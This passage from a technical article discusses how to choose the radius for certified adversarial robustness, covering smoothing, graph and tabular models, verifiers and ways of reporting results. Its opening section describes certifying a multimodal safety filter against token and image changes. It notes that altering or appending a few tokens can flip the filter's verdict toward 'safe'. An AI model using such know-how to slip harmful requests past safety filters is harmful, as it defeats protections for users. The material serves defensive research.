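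Replacing tokens anywhere in the prompt was harder to certify, and the text-only average fell to 1.02 tokens. Delattre and colleagues explain that changing one or two tokens is often enough to switch the filter's decision between safe and unsafe. Some of those changes presumably make the request harmless, in which case the switch is correct.

### One budget for text and images

Some combinations of text and image are harmful although neither part is harmful alone, such as a neutral caption on a particular photograph. An attacker can change both parts at once, which separate certificates for the text and the image don't cover. Suppose a filter's score is 1.0 above its threshold, the worst permitted text change lowers it by 0.6, and the worst permitted image change also lowers it by 0.6. Either change alone leaves the score above the threshold, but both together could take it below.

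Delattre and colleagues certify a joint budget of d appended tokens and an ℓ2 change to the image of up to ε. They add random tokens and Gaussian noise at the same time, and calculate a lower bound on

$$p_{\text{adv}}(d,\varepsilon) = \text{the smallest share of unsafe verdicts within both limits}.$$

The joint certificate holds if this bound exceeds τ. The calculation extends Cohen and colleagues' worst-case argument to both kinds of noise. The Gaussian part makes the combined problem simple enough to solve with a single threshold.

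Their main test used examples from a collection of hateful memes, chosen so that LLaVA-Guard judged the text and the image safe separately but unsafe together:

| Method | Average image radius (ℓ2) | Average appended tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Joint | 3.76 | 3.07 |

The image radius of 3.76 is for an attacker who appends only one token, so the two joint averages don't describe a single guarantee. With three tokens and an image radius of 0.5, the joint method certified 38% of the examples at its better noise setting. With five or more tokens, it certified almost nothing, even with practically no change to the image.

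For a 224 by 224 colour image, an ℓ2 radius of 3.76 allows every value to change by about 2.5 brightness steps. This is larger than the radii that Cohen and colleagues certified on ImageNet, but much of the increase comes from the decision rule. For an image alone, the certified radius is

$$R = \sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(\tau)\right),$$

where p_A is now the share of noisy copies judged unsafe. Under majority voting, τ is one half, and an image with p_A = 0.5 has a radius of zero. With τ = 0.0046%, the same image has a radius of 3.91σ. The cost is likely to be more false alarms, since a harmless request is blocked if more than about one noisy copy in 22,000 looks unsafe.

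The true limits may be higher than the certified ones. In a test on 20 examples, attacks that added four more tokens than the certificate covers raised the share of safe verdicts to about 90% on average, but an attack needs more than 99.995% to get past the filter. The paper doesn't argue that three tokens or an image radius of 3.76 would be enough in practice. Those are the limits the method could certify, and the attacker budget that a certificate needs to cover depends on what the system lets a user submit.

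The label-preserving radius of a meme can also be small. Appending "is a cruel thing to say" adds only a few tokens but could turn an insult into a criticism of it. A filter that blocks the insult and is certified against this addition would also have to block the criticism.

A joint budget also suits records that mix numbers and categories. On census data, Delattre and colleagues allowed up to d changed categories together with an ℓ2 change to the numerical columns, measured in standard deviations. With no changed categories, they still certified over 30% of records at a radius of 1.9. With two changed categories, they certified none beyond 0.75. If ages had a standard deviation of 14 years, a radius of 0.75 would let age alone change by about ten years. They present the experiment as a check that the method works on such data and don't relate either limit to what a person could misreport.

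### Graphs: when a few links change the answer

In a graph, the radius is often the number of links that an attacker may add or remove. A typical task is to assign each research paper in a citation network to a field, using its text and its links to other papers. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) investigated whether changes within the usual radii leave the correct answer unchanged. This is hard to judge because people can't inspect a large graph by eye as they can a photograph.

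The researchers generated artificial graphs with two classes of nodes. Two nodes are linked with probability p if they belong to the same class and q otherwise, and each node has numerical features that depend on its class. Because the researchers knew how the graphs were generated, they could calculate any node's most likely class before and after a change, and they used that class as the correct label.

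The calculation is short if the classes are equally large, p is greater than q, and the features are left out. For a node with k links to its own class and m links to the other, the logarithm of the odds in favour of its own class is

$$(k-m)\,\log\frac{p(1-q)}{q(1-p)}.$$

The sign depends only on whether k is greater than m. Removing a link to the node's own class or adding one to the other class lowers k − m by one, so the most likely class changes after k − m + 1 edits. A paper with two links to its own field and none to the other has a label-preserving radius of three edits, while one with 40 links to its own field and five to the other has a radius of 36. A budget of five edits is too large for the first paper but well within the second's radius. If the features favour a node's own class as strongly as two links would, its radius grows by two.

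Most nodes in real graphs have few links, so even a small budget can be enough to cut many of them off from all their neighbours. Gosch and colleagues found that for most nodes in the artificial graphs, a large fraction of the changes allowed by common budgets altered the correct label. Every graph neural network they assessed kept its original prediction after some of these changes. This is the excessive invariance that Tramèr and colleagues found on MNIST, and it accounted for a considerable part of the networks' apparent robustness. Real graphs showed similar patterns.

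Some earlier work tried to make budgets safer by requiring the altered graph to keep certain overall properties, such as how many nodes have one link, two links and so on. Gosch and colleagues point out that someone could rewire the whole graph without changing these counts by repeatedly swapping the ends of two links. They had more success changing the models instead. Including the known labels of other nodes in the prediction significantly reduced excessive invariance without reducing accuracy or robustness to ordinary adversarial examples.

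The label in Gosch and colleagues' calculation is the one best supported by the available evidence, which may differ from the account's true class. Adding links to a fraudulent account doesn't make it honest, just as a false statement doesn't raise a loan applicant's income. But the classifier's only input is the altered graph, and if accounts with those links and features are more often honest, labeling them fraudulent would be wrong more often than right. A platform that has to catch fraudulent accounts disguised this way needs evidence the attacker can't alter, such as payment records.

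The required radius depends on who controls the links. The owner of a fake account may be able to follow thousands of others but can't make established users follow back, so a realistic budget would count the two kinds of link separately. The usual budgets come from convention. Gosch and colleagues show how to test whether a budget is too large when the process that generated the graph is known. For a real social network, this test would first require a model of that process, and any error in the model would carry over to the label-preserving radius.

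## Whether any general rule can set the radius

To choose a radius for the pressure sensor, the loan records or the social network, someone needed facts that the dataset did not contain. A general rule would avoid this work by giving a radius from the data and the model alone. The following argument concludes that no such rule can exist:

1. A radius is adequate for an input only if it is at least as large as the required radius and smaller than the label-preserving radius.
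2. The required radius depends on the environment or the attacker, and the label-preserving radius depends on the task.
3. A collection of inputs and a model do not determine either of them.
4. For some norms and tasks, the required radius is larger than the label-preserving radius, so no radius is adequate.

If the premises are true, no single radius works for every application, nor does any formula that uses only the data and the model. The second premise follows from the definitions of the two radii, but the others can be disputed.

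The first premise assumes that the model must keep its prediction throughout the ball. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (2023) lists several definitions of robustness that differ on this. Under one, the model must give the same answer for every input in the ball. Under another, it must give each input its own correct label. A third counts only perturbations that leave the correct label unchanged. The last two definitions set no upper limit on the radius, since they let the model change its answer when the correct label changes. But certifying robustness under either of them would require knowing where the correct label changes. Ordinary certificates prove only that a prediction is constant, so the upper limit still applies to them.

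The fourth premise is easy to prove for photographs under ℓ∞. Reducing a photograph's contrast until all its values lie between 0.4 and 0.6 leaves about 51 brightness steps, enough for most people to recognise what it shows. No value in this faded copy differs by more than 0.6 from the matching value in any other photograph of the same size. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.6 around any photograph therefore contains a faded copy of every other photograph of that size, so the label-preserving radius can't be larger than 0.6.

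Many harmless changes to an image are large in ℓ∞ distance. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* gives an example in which random noise, motion blur and a change in colour saturation each alter a photograph of a rose hip by 240/255, or 0.94, but the photograph still shows a rose hip. No ℓ∞ radius is adequate for a camera system that has to withstand such blur.

### The digit and the dot

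A general rule is possible only if the third premise is false, and a thought experiment can test that premise. Suppose an office scans forms that each contain one handwritten digit. Two systems receive the same scans. One reads the digit, and the other checks whether a clerk has marked the margin with an ink dot, a solid block of 2 by 2 pixels.

Suppose the distance is the number of changed pixels, and a scan shows a 3 with a blank margin. Suppose also that at least 20 pixels must change to turn the 3 into another digit, the number that turned a 3 into a 5 in the example from Tramèr and colleagues. The largest admissible radius for the digit reader is then 19. For the dot detector it is 3, because changing four pixels can add a dot. The digit reader must also ignore the clerk's dots, so it needs a radius of at least 4. No radius suits both systems, but a formula that uses only the scans would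 give them the same one.

A rule that also used labels could distinguish the two systems, but systems with identical labels can have different radii too. Suppose two offices look for dots, and every scan they have collected contains either a solid black dot or none. Their labels agree on every scan, and they could use the same trained network. The first office counts a dot if its ink is at least 20% of full darkness, and the second only if it is at least 80%. For a scan with a blank margin, the ℓ∞ label-preserving radius is 0.2 in the first office and 0.8 in the second. The required radius can differ in the same way if one office has a worse scanner.

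The premise depends on what counts as data. An ordinary dataset contains one scan of each form. If the office scanned the same form fifty times, the differences would show how much the scanner varies, and if clerks labelled dots of every darkness, the labels would show the rule's threshold. A formula could use such data, but only because someone had measured the environment and the task. Even then, the largest difference among the fifty scans is only a lower bound on the required radius, and it doesn't show what an attacker might do.

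### A threshold of visibility

One candidate rule sets ε at the point where people begin to notice a change. For tasks that people label by eye, this radius is unlikely to be too large, except for borderline images, because people will nearly always give an image the same label if they can't see the change. But it may well be too small, because blur and dirt on a lens are visible, and Gilmer and colleagues found no real attacker who was limited to invisible changes. The rule has no meaning for a pressure reading, which nobody judges by eye.

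A "perceptual" limit may have little to do with perception in practice. Nurlanov and colleagues use the term for the maximum radius in their training method, which they set to 0.4 on MNIST, 8.8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 1/255 on TinyImageNet. The largest is 102 times the smallest. Changes are harder to see in some images than in others, but a change of 0.4 can turn a black pixel mid-grey, which is easy to see. Tramèr and colleagues altered MNIST digits by hand within that radius, and most became other digits.

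### The largest radius that a certifier can prove

A developer could instead use the largest radius at which the certifier succeeds for enough inputs. This is easy to find, but it changes with the certifier. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) compares several on MNIST under ℓ∞:

| ε | Fastest verifier | Two slower verifiers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0% | 84% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 66% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 22% |

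If the developer wanted a certified accuracy of at least 60%, they could use a radius of 0.2 with the slower verifiers, but not even 0.15 with the fastest. At 0.15, the slower verifiers took about six and twelve times as long as the fastest. The choice between 0.2 and a smaller radius would therefore depend on the computing budget, not on how far a digit can change before it becomes another digit.

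Computing limits also affect the radii in *FocusBranch* (2026), which presents a method for certifying images against changes to a few pixels. The experiments cover most networks at three to six changed pixels, but the largest network and the CIFAR-10 network only at three, because their bounds are already loose at that radius. Most networks had a time limit of 30 minutes, while some earlier work allowed five hours. A clerk's dot changes four pixels, so a three-pixel certificate would not cover it.

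A sharp drop in certified accuracy is not enough to determine the radius. *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026) reports that a network for a standard power grid model had certificates for 54.5% of nodes at a radius of 0.02, 2.2% at 0.05 and none at 0.1. The paper treats about 2% of the normalised input range as the limit for meaningful guarantees for this model, and says that larger changes need tighter verification or a more robust model. That is a fair description of the model and the verifier, but it doesn't tell a grid operator whether 2% is enough. If the operator's meters can be off by 5% of the range, the required radius is 0.05. The low share of certified nodes is then a reason to distrust the model at that radius, and lowering the radius to 0.02 would hide the problem.

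### A target success rate for attacks

Gerlach and colleagues proposed an algorithm to replace arbitrary choices of radius for decision trees. It uses the share of a model's accuracy that an attacker can destroy:

$$\eta(\varepsilon) = 1 - \frac{\text{adversarial accuracy at } \varepsilon}{\text{clean accuracy}}.$$

Clean accuracy is the accuracy on unaltered inputs, and adversarial accuracy is the accuracy after an attacker makes the worst possible change within ε. The algorithm searches for the ε at which η is 10%. It starts with a guess for ε and an ordinary random forest, which is a set of decision trees that vote. An exact solver finds the test inputs that an attacker could make the forest misclassify, and the algorithm adjusts ε until η is close to 10%.

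On a small wine dataset, this gave a radius of 0.05. In later tests at that radius, an ordinary forest had a clean accuracy of 0.97 and an adversarial accuracy of 0.86, so η was 1 − 0.86/0.97, or 11%.

The 10% target was set low partly because attack detectors would probably flag large changes. However, the algorithm doesn't include a detector, so the 10% isn't tied to what a detector would miss.

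The rule's main weakness is that η depends on the model. The algorithm gave a radius of 0.000152 for a dataset of card fraud. Gerlach and colleagues then tested several kinds of tree model at that radius, and their median accuracies give very different success rates:

| Model for card fraud | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees, ordinary training | 0.76 | 0.03 | 96% |
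| Random forest, ordinary training | 0.77 | 0.10 | 87% |
| Robust Trees | 0.74 | 0.41 | 45% |
| Robust random forest | 0.76 | 0.73 | 4% |
| Groot random forest | 0.77 | 0.76 | 1% |
| Robust Boost | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0% |

The task and the radius are the same in every row, but by the 10% rule the radius is far too large for the boosted trees and too small for the Groot forest. A model that always gives the same answer would have an η of zero at every radius, so the rule couldn't set a radius for it.

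Two ordinary forests can also lose very different amounts of accuracy at the same radius. The algorithm chose this radius because an ordinary forest lost about 10% of its accuracy there, but the ordinary forest in the table, which Gerlach and colleagues trained separately after retuning its settings, lost 87%. On the other five datasets, attack success rates against the ordinary forests ranged from 1% to 29%, and only two were close to 10%. The researchers also found that forests with deeper trees tended to get smaller radii on the larger or more complex datasets, even though tree depth doesn't change what a fraudster can do.

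A radius of 0.000152 would be hard to defend as a limit on how much fraudsters can change a transaction. If payments in a dataset ranged from €0 to €10,000 and the developer rescaled them to run from 0 to 1, this radius would let an amount change by only €1.52. The rule is more useful for comparing training methods, as Gerlach and colleagues did. They needed one radius per dataset at which the methods would give different results, and the methods did differ on the fraud data.

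### A procedure instead of a number

There may still be a general procedure for choosing a radius. A developer can list the changes that the application must withstand, find out where the correct answer changes, and pick a radius between the two limits. If no such radius exists, the developer can change the norm, improve the sensor or relax the requirement. Similarly, bridge engineers have no single load that suits every bridge, but they have a standard method for working out the load from the traffic and the wind.

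The argument against a general rule excludes only procedures whose inputs are an ordinary dataset and a model. It doesn't contradict this procedure, which uses facts about the application. The conclusion is therefore narrower than it may first appear, but it still applies to the rules based on visibility, provable radius and attack success, which were all attempts to set the radius without such facts.

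### A radius for each input

Another response is to give each input its own radius, which avoids a problem with fixed radii. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017) points out that only a classifier that always gives the same answer can keep its prediction constant within some fixed radius of every possible input. Any other classifier has boundaries between its classes, and its prediction is constant only within a small radius of inputs close to a boundary. Giraudon, Gripon and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an intrinsic definition of robustness for a classifier*, note that this applies even to a perfect classifier, and that nobody knows in advance which inputs are close to a boundary.

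A single radius can also fail abruptly when it is slightly too large. Suppose half of all inputs are at 0 on a line with label A, and the other half are at 1 with label B. A classifier that switches at 0.5 labels both correctly and is robust at any radius below 0.5. Just above 0.5, it is robust at neither point, while a classifier that always answers A is correct and robust for half of the inputs. No classifier can do better at that radius, so training for robust accuracy could produce a model that is wrong half the time. More generally, Chowdhury and Urner (2021) prove in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* that, for some distributions, a radius slightly above the safe range makes the most accurate classifier and the most robust one disagree on half of the inputs.

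They argue that the radius should vary from place to place, and give an example with four points in a plane:

| Point | Label | Distance to nearest point with the other label | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0.9) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| (−1, 1.1) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| (1, 0.9) | 0 | 1.1 | 0.55 |
| (1, 2) | 1 | 1.1 | 0.55 |

A single radius can't exceed 0.1 because of the two points on the left. A classifier that switches labels at a height of 1 everywhere is robust at that radius, but its boundary passes needlessly close to (1, 0.9). If each point's radius is instead half its distance to the nearest point with the other label, the boundary has to stay at least 0.55 away from the points on the right.

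In *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021) call a fixed radius for all inputs "artificial" and go further by replacing the ball around each input with the region of all points closer to that input than to any input of the other class. This region can extend far on the side facing away from the other class. They prove that a classifier can be constant on each of these regions without losing accuracy, and that no equally accurate classifier can have larger regions around every input. Nearest-neighbour methods approach this ideal as the data grow, if the number of voting neighbours grows faster than the logarithm of the number of examples.

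Both methods find the upper limit from the distances between labelled examples, so, like class separation, they miss label changes that don't appear in the dataset. Chowdhury and Urner acknowledge that a data sample can't directly provide the ideal version of their measure, because that version depends on the best possible classifier. Neither method gives the radius an application requires. For example, if the two points on the left came from a sensor with an error of 0.3, their maximum radius of 0.1 would be too small to cover that error.

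Nurlanov and colleagues set each input's radius to the largest at which the model can currently be certified, up to a preset maximum. On MNIST, where the maximum was 0.4, the average certified radius was 0.38, so at least 80% of the test digits must have had a certified radius above 0.3. Yet about a quarter of the digits altered by hand within a radius of 0.3 had become other digits. The method adapted the radii to what could be proved about the network, and only the preset maximum kept them from growing further.

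Giraudon and colleagues' measure of robustness has a similar limit as a guide to the radius. They compare each input's radius with the model's loss, a number that is small when the model is confidently right. For a two-class linear model trained by logistic regression, the loss ℓ determines the critical epsilon exactly:

$$r = \frac{-\log(e^{\ell}-1)}{\|w\|}.$$

For the linear classifier with w = (3, 4) and a score of 8, the top of the fraction is 8 and the result is 1.6, as before. But the task's specification gave that input a label-preserving radius of 1. The loss shows how far the model's answer extends, whether or not it should extend that far. (Giraudon and colleagues use the relationship to compare classifiers and don't propose it as a way of setting ε.)

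### A distance that follows the correct label

The most ambitious alternative is to replace the norm. A better distance might assign small values to all changes that preserve the label and large values to those that alter it, which would make the radius easy to choose.

A distance is aligned with the correct labels if, for every input x, every input with the same label is closer to x than any input with a different label. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier.

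Someone with an aligned distance for handwritten digits can use it to build a perfect classifier. They collect ten labelled images, one of each digit, and give any new image the label of the closest one. If the new image is a 3, the collected 3 must be closer to it than the other nine, so the answer is always right. Conversely, someone with a perfect classifier can define an aligned distance, which is 0 between two inputs if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 otherwise.

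This is a strong objection to the search for an ideal distance, but it does not rule out a useful approximation. The lemma shows only that the two problems are equally hard, and researchers have built very good digit classifiers without building a perfect one.

Alignment is also a much stronger condition than certification needs. It requires every possible 3 to be closer to a given 3 than any 5 is, including a 5 that differs from it by a few pixels. A developer only needs a ball that contains the required changes and none that alter the label. In the example with the worse sensor, an ℓ∞ ball met this need even though the ℓ∞ distance is not aligned with that task. The distance that is 0 between inputs with the same label and 1 between all others would not help anyone certify a model either. A ball of radius 0.5 would contain every input with the same label, so certifying the model on that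 ball would mean proving it right about the whole class.

*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* proposes a distance that falls between a norm and a perfect classifier. It measures a change δ against the directions in which the correct label eventually changes:

$$d(x,\delta) = \sup_{u} \frac{\max(\langle \delta, u\rangle, 0)}{g(x,u)}.$$

Here u is one of these unsafe directions, g(x, u) is how far x can move in that direction before its correct label changes, and ⟨δ, u⟩ is how far δ moves along it. The supremum is the largest ratio. Any change that alters the correct label has a value of at least 1, so 1 is a natural threshold for every task. This is consistent with the argument against a general number, because the distance itself now depends on knowledge of the task. Computing the exact distance requires knowing the correct label of every input.

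Even with that knowledge, there may be no adequate threshold. The specification in the linear example required "plus" whenever the first coordinate was above 2. Starting from (3, 1), raising the second coordinate by 3 therefore doesn't change the correct label. But one unsafe direction runs diagonally, towards a smaller first coordinate and a larger second one. The boundary is 1.41 away in that direction, and the change moves 2.12 along it, so its value is 2.12/1.41, or 1.5. If the second sensor can be wrong by 3, the threshold has to be at least 1.5. A threshold that high also admits a drop of 1.2 in the first coordinate, which changes the correct label to "minus".

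The practical version uses labelled training images in place of the unknown boundaries. For each ImageNet photograph, it takes the directions towards 50 representative images of every other class and assumes that the label changes halfway to each image. The researchers describe the halfway point as a heuristic, and they chose 50 by testing several values.

They tested it with 150 kinds and strengths of image corruption, such as blur, fog and compression, on 5,000 photographs. No ℓ∞ threshold could exclude the label changes without also excluding many of the corruptions. Their distance could, and so could DreamSim, a learned distance trained on people's judgements of similarity. However, each label change in this test replaced one whole photograph with another. Replacing only the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple is a much smaller change, so a threshold that excludes whole replacements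 might still admit it.

Learned distances are also neural networks themselves, and the same paper notes that attackers can fool them too. A certificate based on one would therefore depend on a network that may not be robust. The right distance also depends on the task. People would probably judge two scans of a form almost identical if they differed only by a small dot in the margin. A distance trained on that judgement would suit the office's digit reader but not its dot detector.

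## Reporting results without fixing one radius

A researcher who publishes a model usually doesn't know whether someone will use it to read digits or look for dots, so any single radius in the results will be wrong for some users. One alternative is to report certified accuracy at every radius, so each user can look up the value for their application.

### Two curves that cross

If a test set has n inputs and r_i is the certified radius of input x_i, the curve of certified accuracy is

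$$C(\varepsilon) = \frac{\text{number of inputs that the model classifies correctly with } r_i \ge \varepsilon}{n}.$$

It starts at the model's ordinary accuracy and never rises.

Suppose we test two models on the same ten inputs. Model A misclassifies one and has certified radii of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5 on the others. Model B misclassifies three and has certified radii of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 on the others.

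| ε | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 70% |
| 0.15 | 70% | 60% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 60% |
| 0.35 | 30% | 50% |
| 0.55 | 0% | 40% |

The curves for A and B cross at 0.2, so A is the better choice for someone whose sensor can be off by 0.15, and B for someone whose sensor can be off by 0.25. A paper that reported results at only one of these radii would mislead the other user. The same reversal occurs on CIFAR-10, where the methods of Wong and Gowal rank in opposite orders at the two conventional radii.

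The curves also show how precisely a user needs to know the required radius. If the user knows only that it lies between 0.05 and 0.18, further measurement wouldn't change the choice, because A is better throughout that range. If it could be anywhere between 0.15 and 0.25, the choice depends on where it falls, so the user has to measure more carefully.

### The critical epsilons of twelve networks

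Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, drew such curves from critical epsilons instead of certified radii from a loose method. They argue that a single accuracy figure requires an expert to specify an acceptable perturbation in advance, which the expert may not be able to do. The figure also doesn't show whether inputs pass narrowly or by a wide margin.

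One study used a complete verifier to search a grid of 200 radii from 0.001 to 0.399 for each image, under ℓ∞. It ran two queries at once, since the answer to one can make the other unnecessary. Compared with running one query at a time, this shortened the wait by about a third but used a quarter more computing. The search took about 12 queries and three and a half hours of processor time per image and network.

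The result is the largest radius on the grid at which the verifier proved robustness, so it is a lower bound on the critical epsilon. It is normally within 0.002 of the true value. In 61 of 2,301 cases, the verifier ran out of time or memory near the boundary, which left a wider gap.

The twelve networks were fully connected MNIST classifiers with ordinary training, all common in verification research. Bosman and colleagues tested each on the first 100 training digits and the first 100 test digits, leaving out those it misclassified. Two networks changed places on the training digits:

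| ε | relu_4_1024 | net |
|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 93% | 100% |
| 0.04 | 66% | 49% |

The network relu_4_1024 had the highest median critical epsilon of the twelve, but some of its digits were easier to attack than any of net's. The choice of network therefore depends on whether typical inputs or the weakest ones matter more.

These percentages are shares of the correctly classified digits. One of the twelve networks classified only 75.7% of the MNIST test set correctly, so its certified accuracy could not exceed 75.7% even if every correct prediction were robust. A user comparing such curves has to multiply each one by its network's ordinary accuracy.

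For 11 of the 12 networks, a statistical test did not reject a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the critical epsilons follow a bell curve. (With only about 100 digits per network, the test could miss moderate departures from that shape.) If the shape is right, two numbers describe the whole curve. The share of inputs with a critical epsilon above ε is

$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln \varepsilon - \mu}{s}\right),$$

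where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithms. For an invented network with a median of 0.04 and s = 0.5, about 92% of inputs are robust at 0.02 and about 8% at 0.08.

The distributions for training and test digits did not differ significantly. The critical epsilons of individual digits were less consistent from one network to another. The rank correlation between two networks' critical epsilons (1 if both order the digits identically, 0 if the orders are unrelated) averaged 0.55 on training digits and 0.39 on test digits. Two networks can therefore have similar curves but fail on different inputs. If some inputs matter more than others, such as stop signs in a set of traffic signs, the user needs a separate curve for them.

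### When the curve becomes a band

The log-normal shape did not hold in general. Bosman and colleagues also tested adversarially trained networks, convolutional networks, and networks for CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. The shape did not fit most of the adversarially trained networks, though for one traffic-sign network it fit only the adversarially trained versions.

The verifier also performed poorly on these networks. For CIFAR-10, between 19% and 62% of the test images had no successful query at any radius. For traffic signs, the average gap between the largest radius with a proof and the smallest with a known adversarial example ranged from 0.005 to 0.048 across networks. For some networks, this gap was larger than the conventional radius of 8/255 (about 0.031).

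In such cases Bosman and colleagues plot two curves, one from the radii at which robustness has been proved and one from the radii at which an adversarial example is known, and shade the band between them. If the bands of two models overlap at the radius a user needs, the results don't show which model is better there. Adversarial training generally made networks both more robust and harder to verify, so the band can be widest for the models a user would most want.

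### Fixing the failure rate instead

*Robustness Margin*, by Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues, fixes the share of inputs that may fail to be robust, for example 5%, and reports the radius on the curve at which exactly that share fails. For the invented log-normal network above, the margin at 5% is 0.04 × e^(−1.645 × 0.5), or about 0.018.

They also calculate how uncertain this radius is. With 100 critical epsilons in ascending order, a 95% confidence interval for the 5% margin runs from the second-smallest value to the eleventh-smallest, whatever the shape of the distribution. With only 20 images, there is a 36% chance that none belongs to the weakest 5%, so the sample may contain no information about that group. In tests on three MNIST networks, the method needed at least 200 images to identify the more robust of two networks reliably. A version that assumes a log-normal distribution needed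 about 100, but it is risky for the adversarially trained networks whose critical epsilons don't follow that distribution.

Kielhöfer and colleagues say the margin reduces the reliance on a domain expert, because engineers already set acceptable failure rates. The margin makes two models easier to compare, but it describes only the network, so someone still has to know the radius the application requires to judge whether the network is adequate. If that radius is 0.05, a network with a margin of 0.018 at the 5% failure rate is inadequate. The ranking of models can also change with the permitted failure rate, as it does with the radius.

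### Why an average is a poor substitute

Papers on randomized smoothing often condense the curve into the average certified radius, counting each misclassified input as zero. This average equals the area under the curve, which is 0.25 for model A and 0.39 for model B. Model B has the higher average but is the wrong choice for the user who needs a radius of 0.15. The average doesn't require choosing a single radius, but it gives equal weight to every radius, including those that no application requires.

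Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, surveyed 13 papers from leading conferences. Ten of them customised the base model and claimed the best results to date. Seven of those ten based the claim on average certified radius alone, without an improvement at every radius.

Their main theoretical objection is that a useless classifier can have an average as high as one likes. Take a classifier that always gives the most common of K classes. It is right about at least 1/K of the inputs, and each of those reaches the largest radius that smoothing can certify with N noisy copies and a permitted failure probability of α. Its average certified radius is therefore at least

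$$\frac{\sigma}{K}\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\alpha^{1/N}\right).$$

This grows without limit as N increases. To exceed an average of M, it is enough to use more than log α / log Φ(MK/σ) noisy copies. (The formula in the paper's appendix has this fraction upside down, which doesn't affect the argument.)

In practice, the constant classifier's average grows extremely slowly with the number of copies. On CIFAR-10, with ten equally common classes, σ = 1 and the usual 100,000 copies, its average is 0.38, while an ordinary smoothed network reaches 0.534. The constant classifier would need about 150 million copies per image to match that. The theorem shows that a useless model can get a high average, but no such model would rank first in a CIFAR-10 table at the usual settings.

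With two classes the problem appears at ordinary sample sizes. Sun and colleagues compare a constant classifier, which is right about half of a balanced dataset, with a classifier that picks the correct class for 90% of the noisy copies of every input. With σ = 1 and α = 0.001, their averages are:

| Noisy copies per input | Always the same answer | Right on 90% of copies |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
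| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking of the two classifiers changes twice as the number of copies increases, although the classifiers themselves stay the same. Beyond 200 copies, the constant classifier always ranks higher. The curves show that with 100,000 copies, the 90% classifier certifies every input up to a radius of about 1.26 and none beyond it, while the constant classifier certifies half of the inputs up to 3.81.

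The average certified radius also favours inputs that are already easy, because the radius grows faster as the probability p of the correct class approaches 1. Its growth rate is σ/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is its cumulative distribution function. This rate is about 2.5σ at p = 0.5, 37σ at 0.99 and 297σ at 0.999. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 on one easy image adds as much to the average as raising it from 0 to about 0.76 on a very hard one.

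### Training for the average

Sun and colleagues then tested whether a network could reach a top score by concentrating on easy images. For σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, they trained with random noise for 70 of 150 passes through the data, then discarded the images that the network classified correctly in fewer than 40% of noisy copies, a fifth of the training set. After that, they showed the network the easiest remaining images more often and replaced much of the random noise with equally strong noise chosen to mislead it. The table compares the result with plain noise training and with CAT-RS, the earlier method with the highest average.

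| Training | Average radius | ε = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise only | 0.562 | 68.7% | 57.6% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 56.8% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% |
| Sun and colleagues | 0.760 | 59.3% | 54.8% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

The network with the lowest average is the best choice for a user who needs a radius of 0.25. The lead over CAT-RS is only 0.003 at this σ, compared with 0.029 at σ = 1 (0.844 against 0.815).

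Most of the loss at small radii came from the misleading noise rather than from ignoring hard images. When Sun and colleagues discarded the hard images and favoured the easy ones but kept the random noise, accuracy at radius zero was 68.5%, almost the same as for plain noise training, and certified accuracy was higher at every other radius they list. At σ = 1, however, discarding and reweighting alone lowered accuracy at radius zero by almost three percentage points.

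They acknowledge that the newer training methods have made real progress at large radii. But they object to a score that hides worse performance at small radii, and they recommend two replacements.

They suggest reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius over several values of σ, provided everyone certifies with the same number of copies and the same α. For their own method, this gives 69.1% at radius 0.25, 38.9% at 1.0 and 20.6% at 2.0. These figures come from three networks, each with a different σ, so no user can have all three at once. A curve of these best results needs each radius labeled with the σ used.

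If the number of noisy copies per image varies, Sun and colleagues suggest reporting the distribution of p, the share of copies that the base classifier gets right. A user can convert this distribution into expected certified accuracy for any sampling budget. Suppose a small device can process only 100 copies per image, and its owner wants a radius of 0.5 with σ = 1 and α = 1%. The lowest p expected to give that radius is 0.81. In Sun and colleagues' network, 31.6% of the CIFAR-10 images reach this value, and that share is the expected certified accuracy. With 100,000 copies and α = 0.1%, the same network certifies 36.5%, so a certified-accuracy curve is incomplete without its sampling budget.

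### What a radius of 2 means

Even with a complete curve, a user may not be able to interpret the radius axis. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that a certified radius of 2 conveys little about the risk for an arbitrary dataset. Depending on the dataset, all the other examples might lie within that distance, or none of them.

The same radius can describe very different changes. On MNIST, an ℓ2 radius of 2 covers most of the distance to another class, since the closest training digits with different labels are 2.4 apart. On a 224 by 224 colour photograph, it allows every pixel value to change by 1.3 brightness steps. In a table with columns measured in standard deviations, it could let an applicant's age change by 28 years if the standard deviation of age is 14 years. Cullen and colleagues call for techniques that put certified sizes in context and suggest mapping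 where a dataset's examples lie. Such a map would help, though the distance to the nearest collected example can be much larger than the label-preserving radius.

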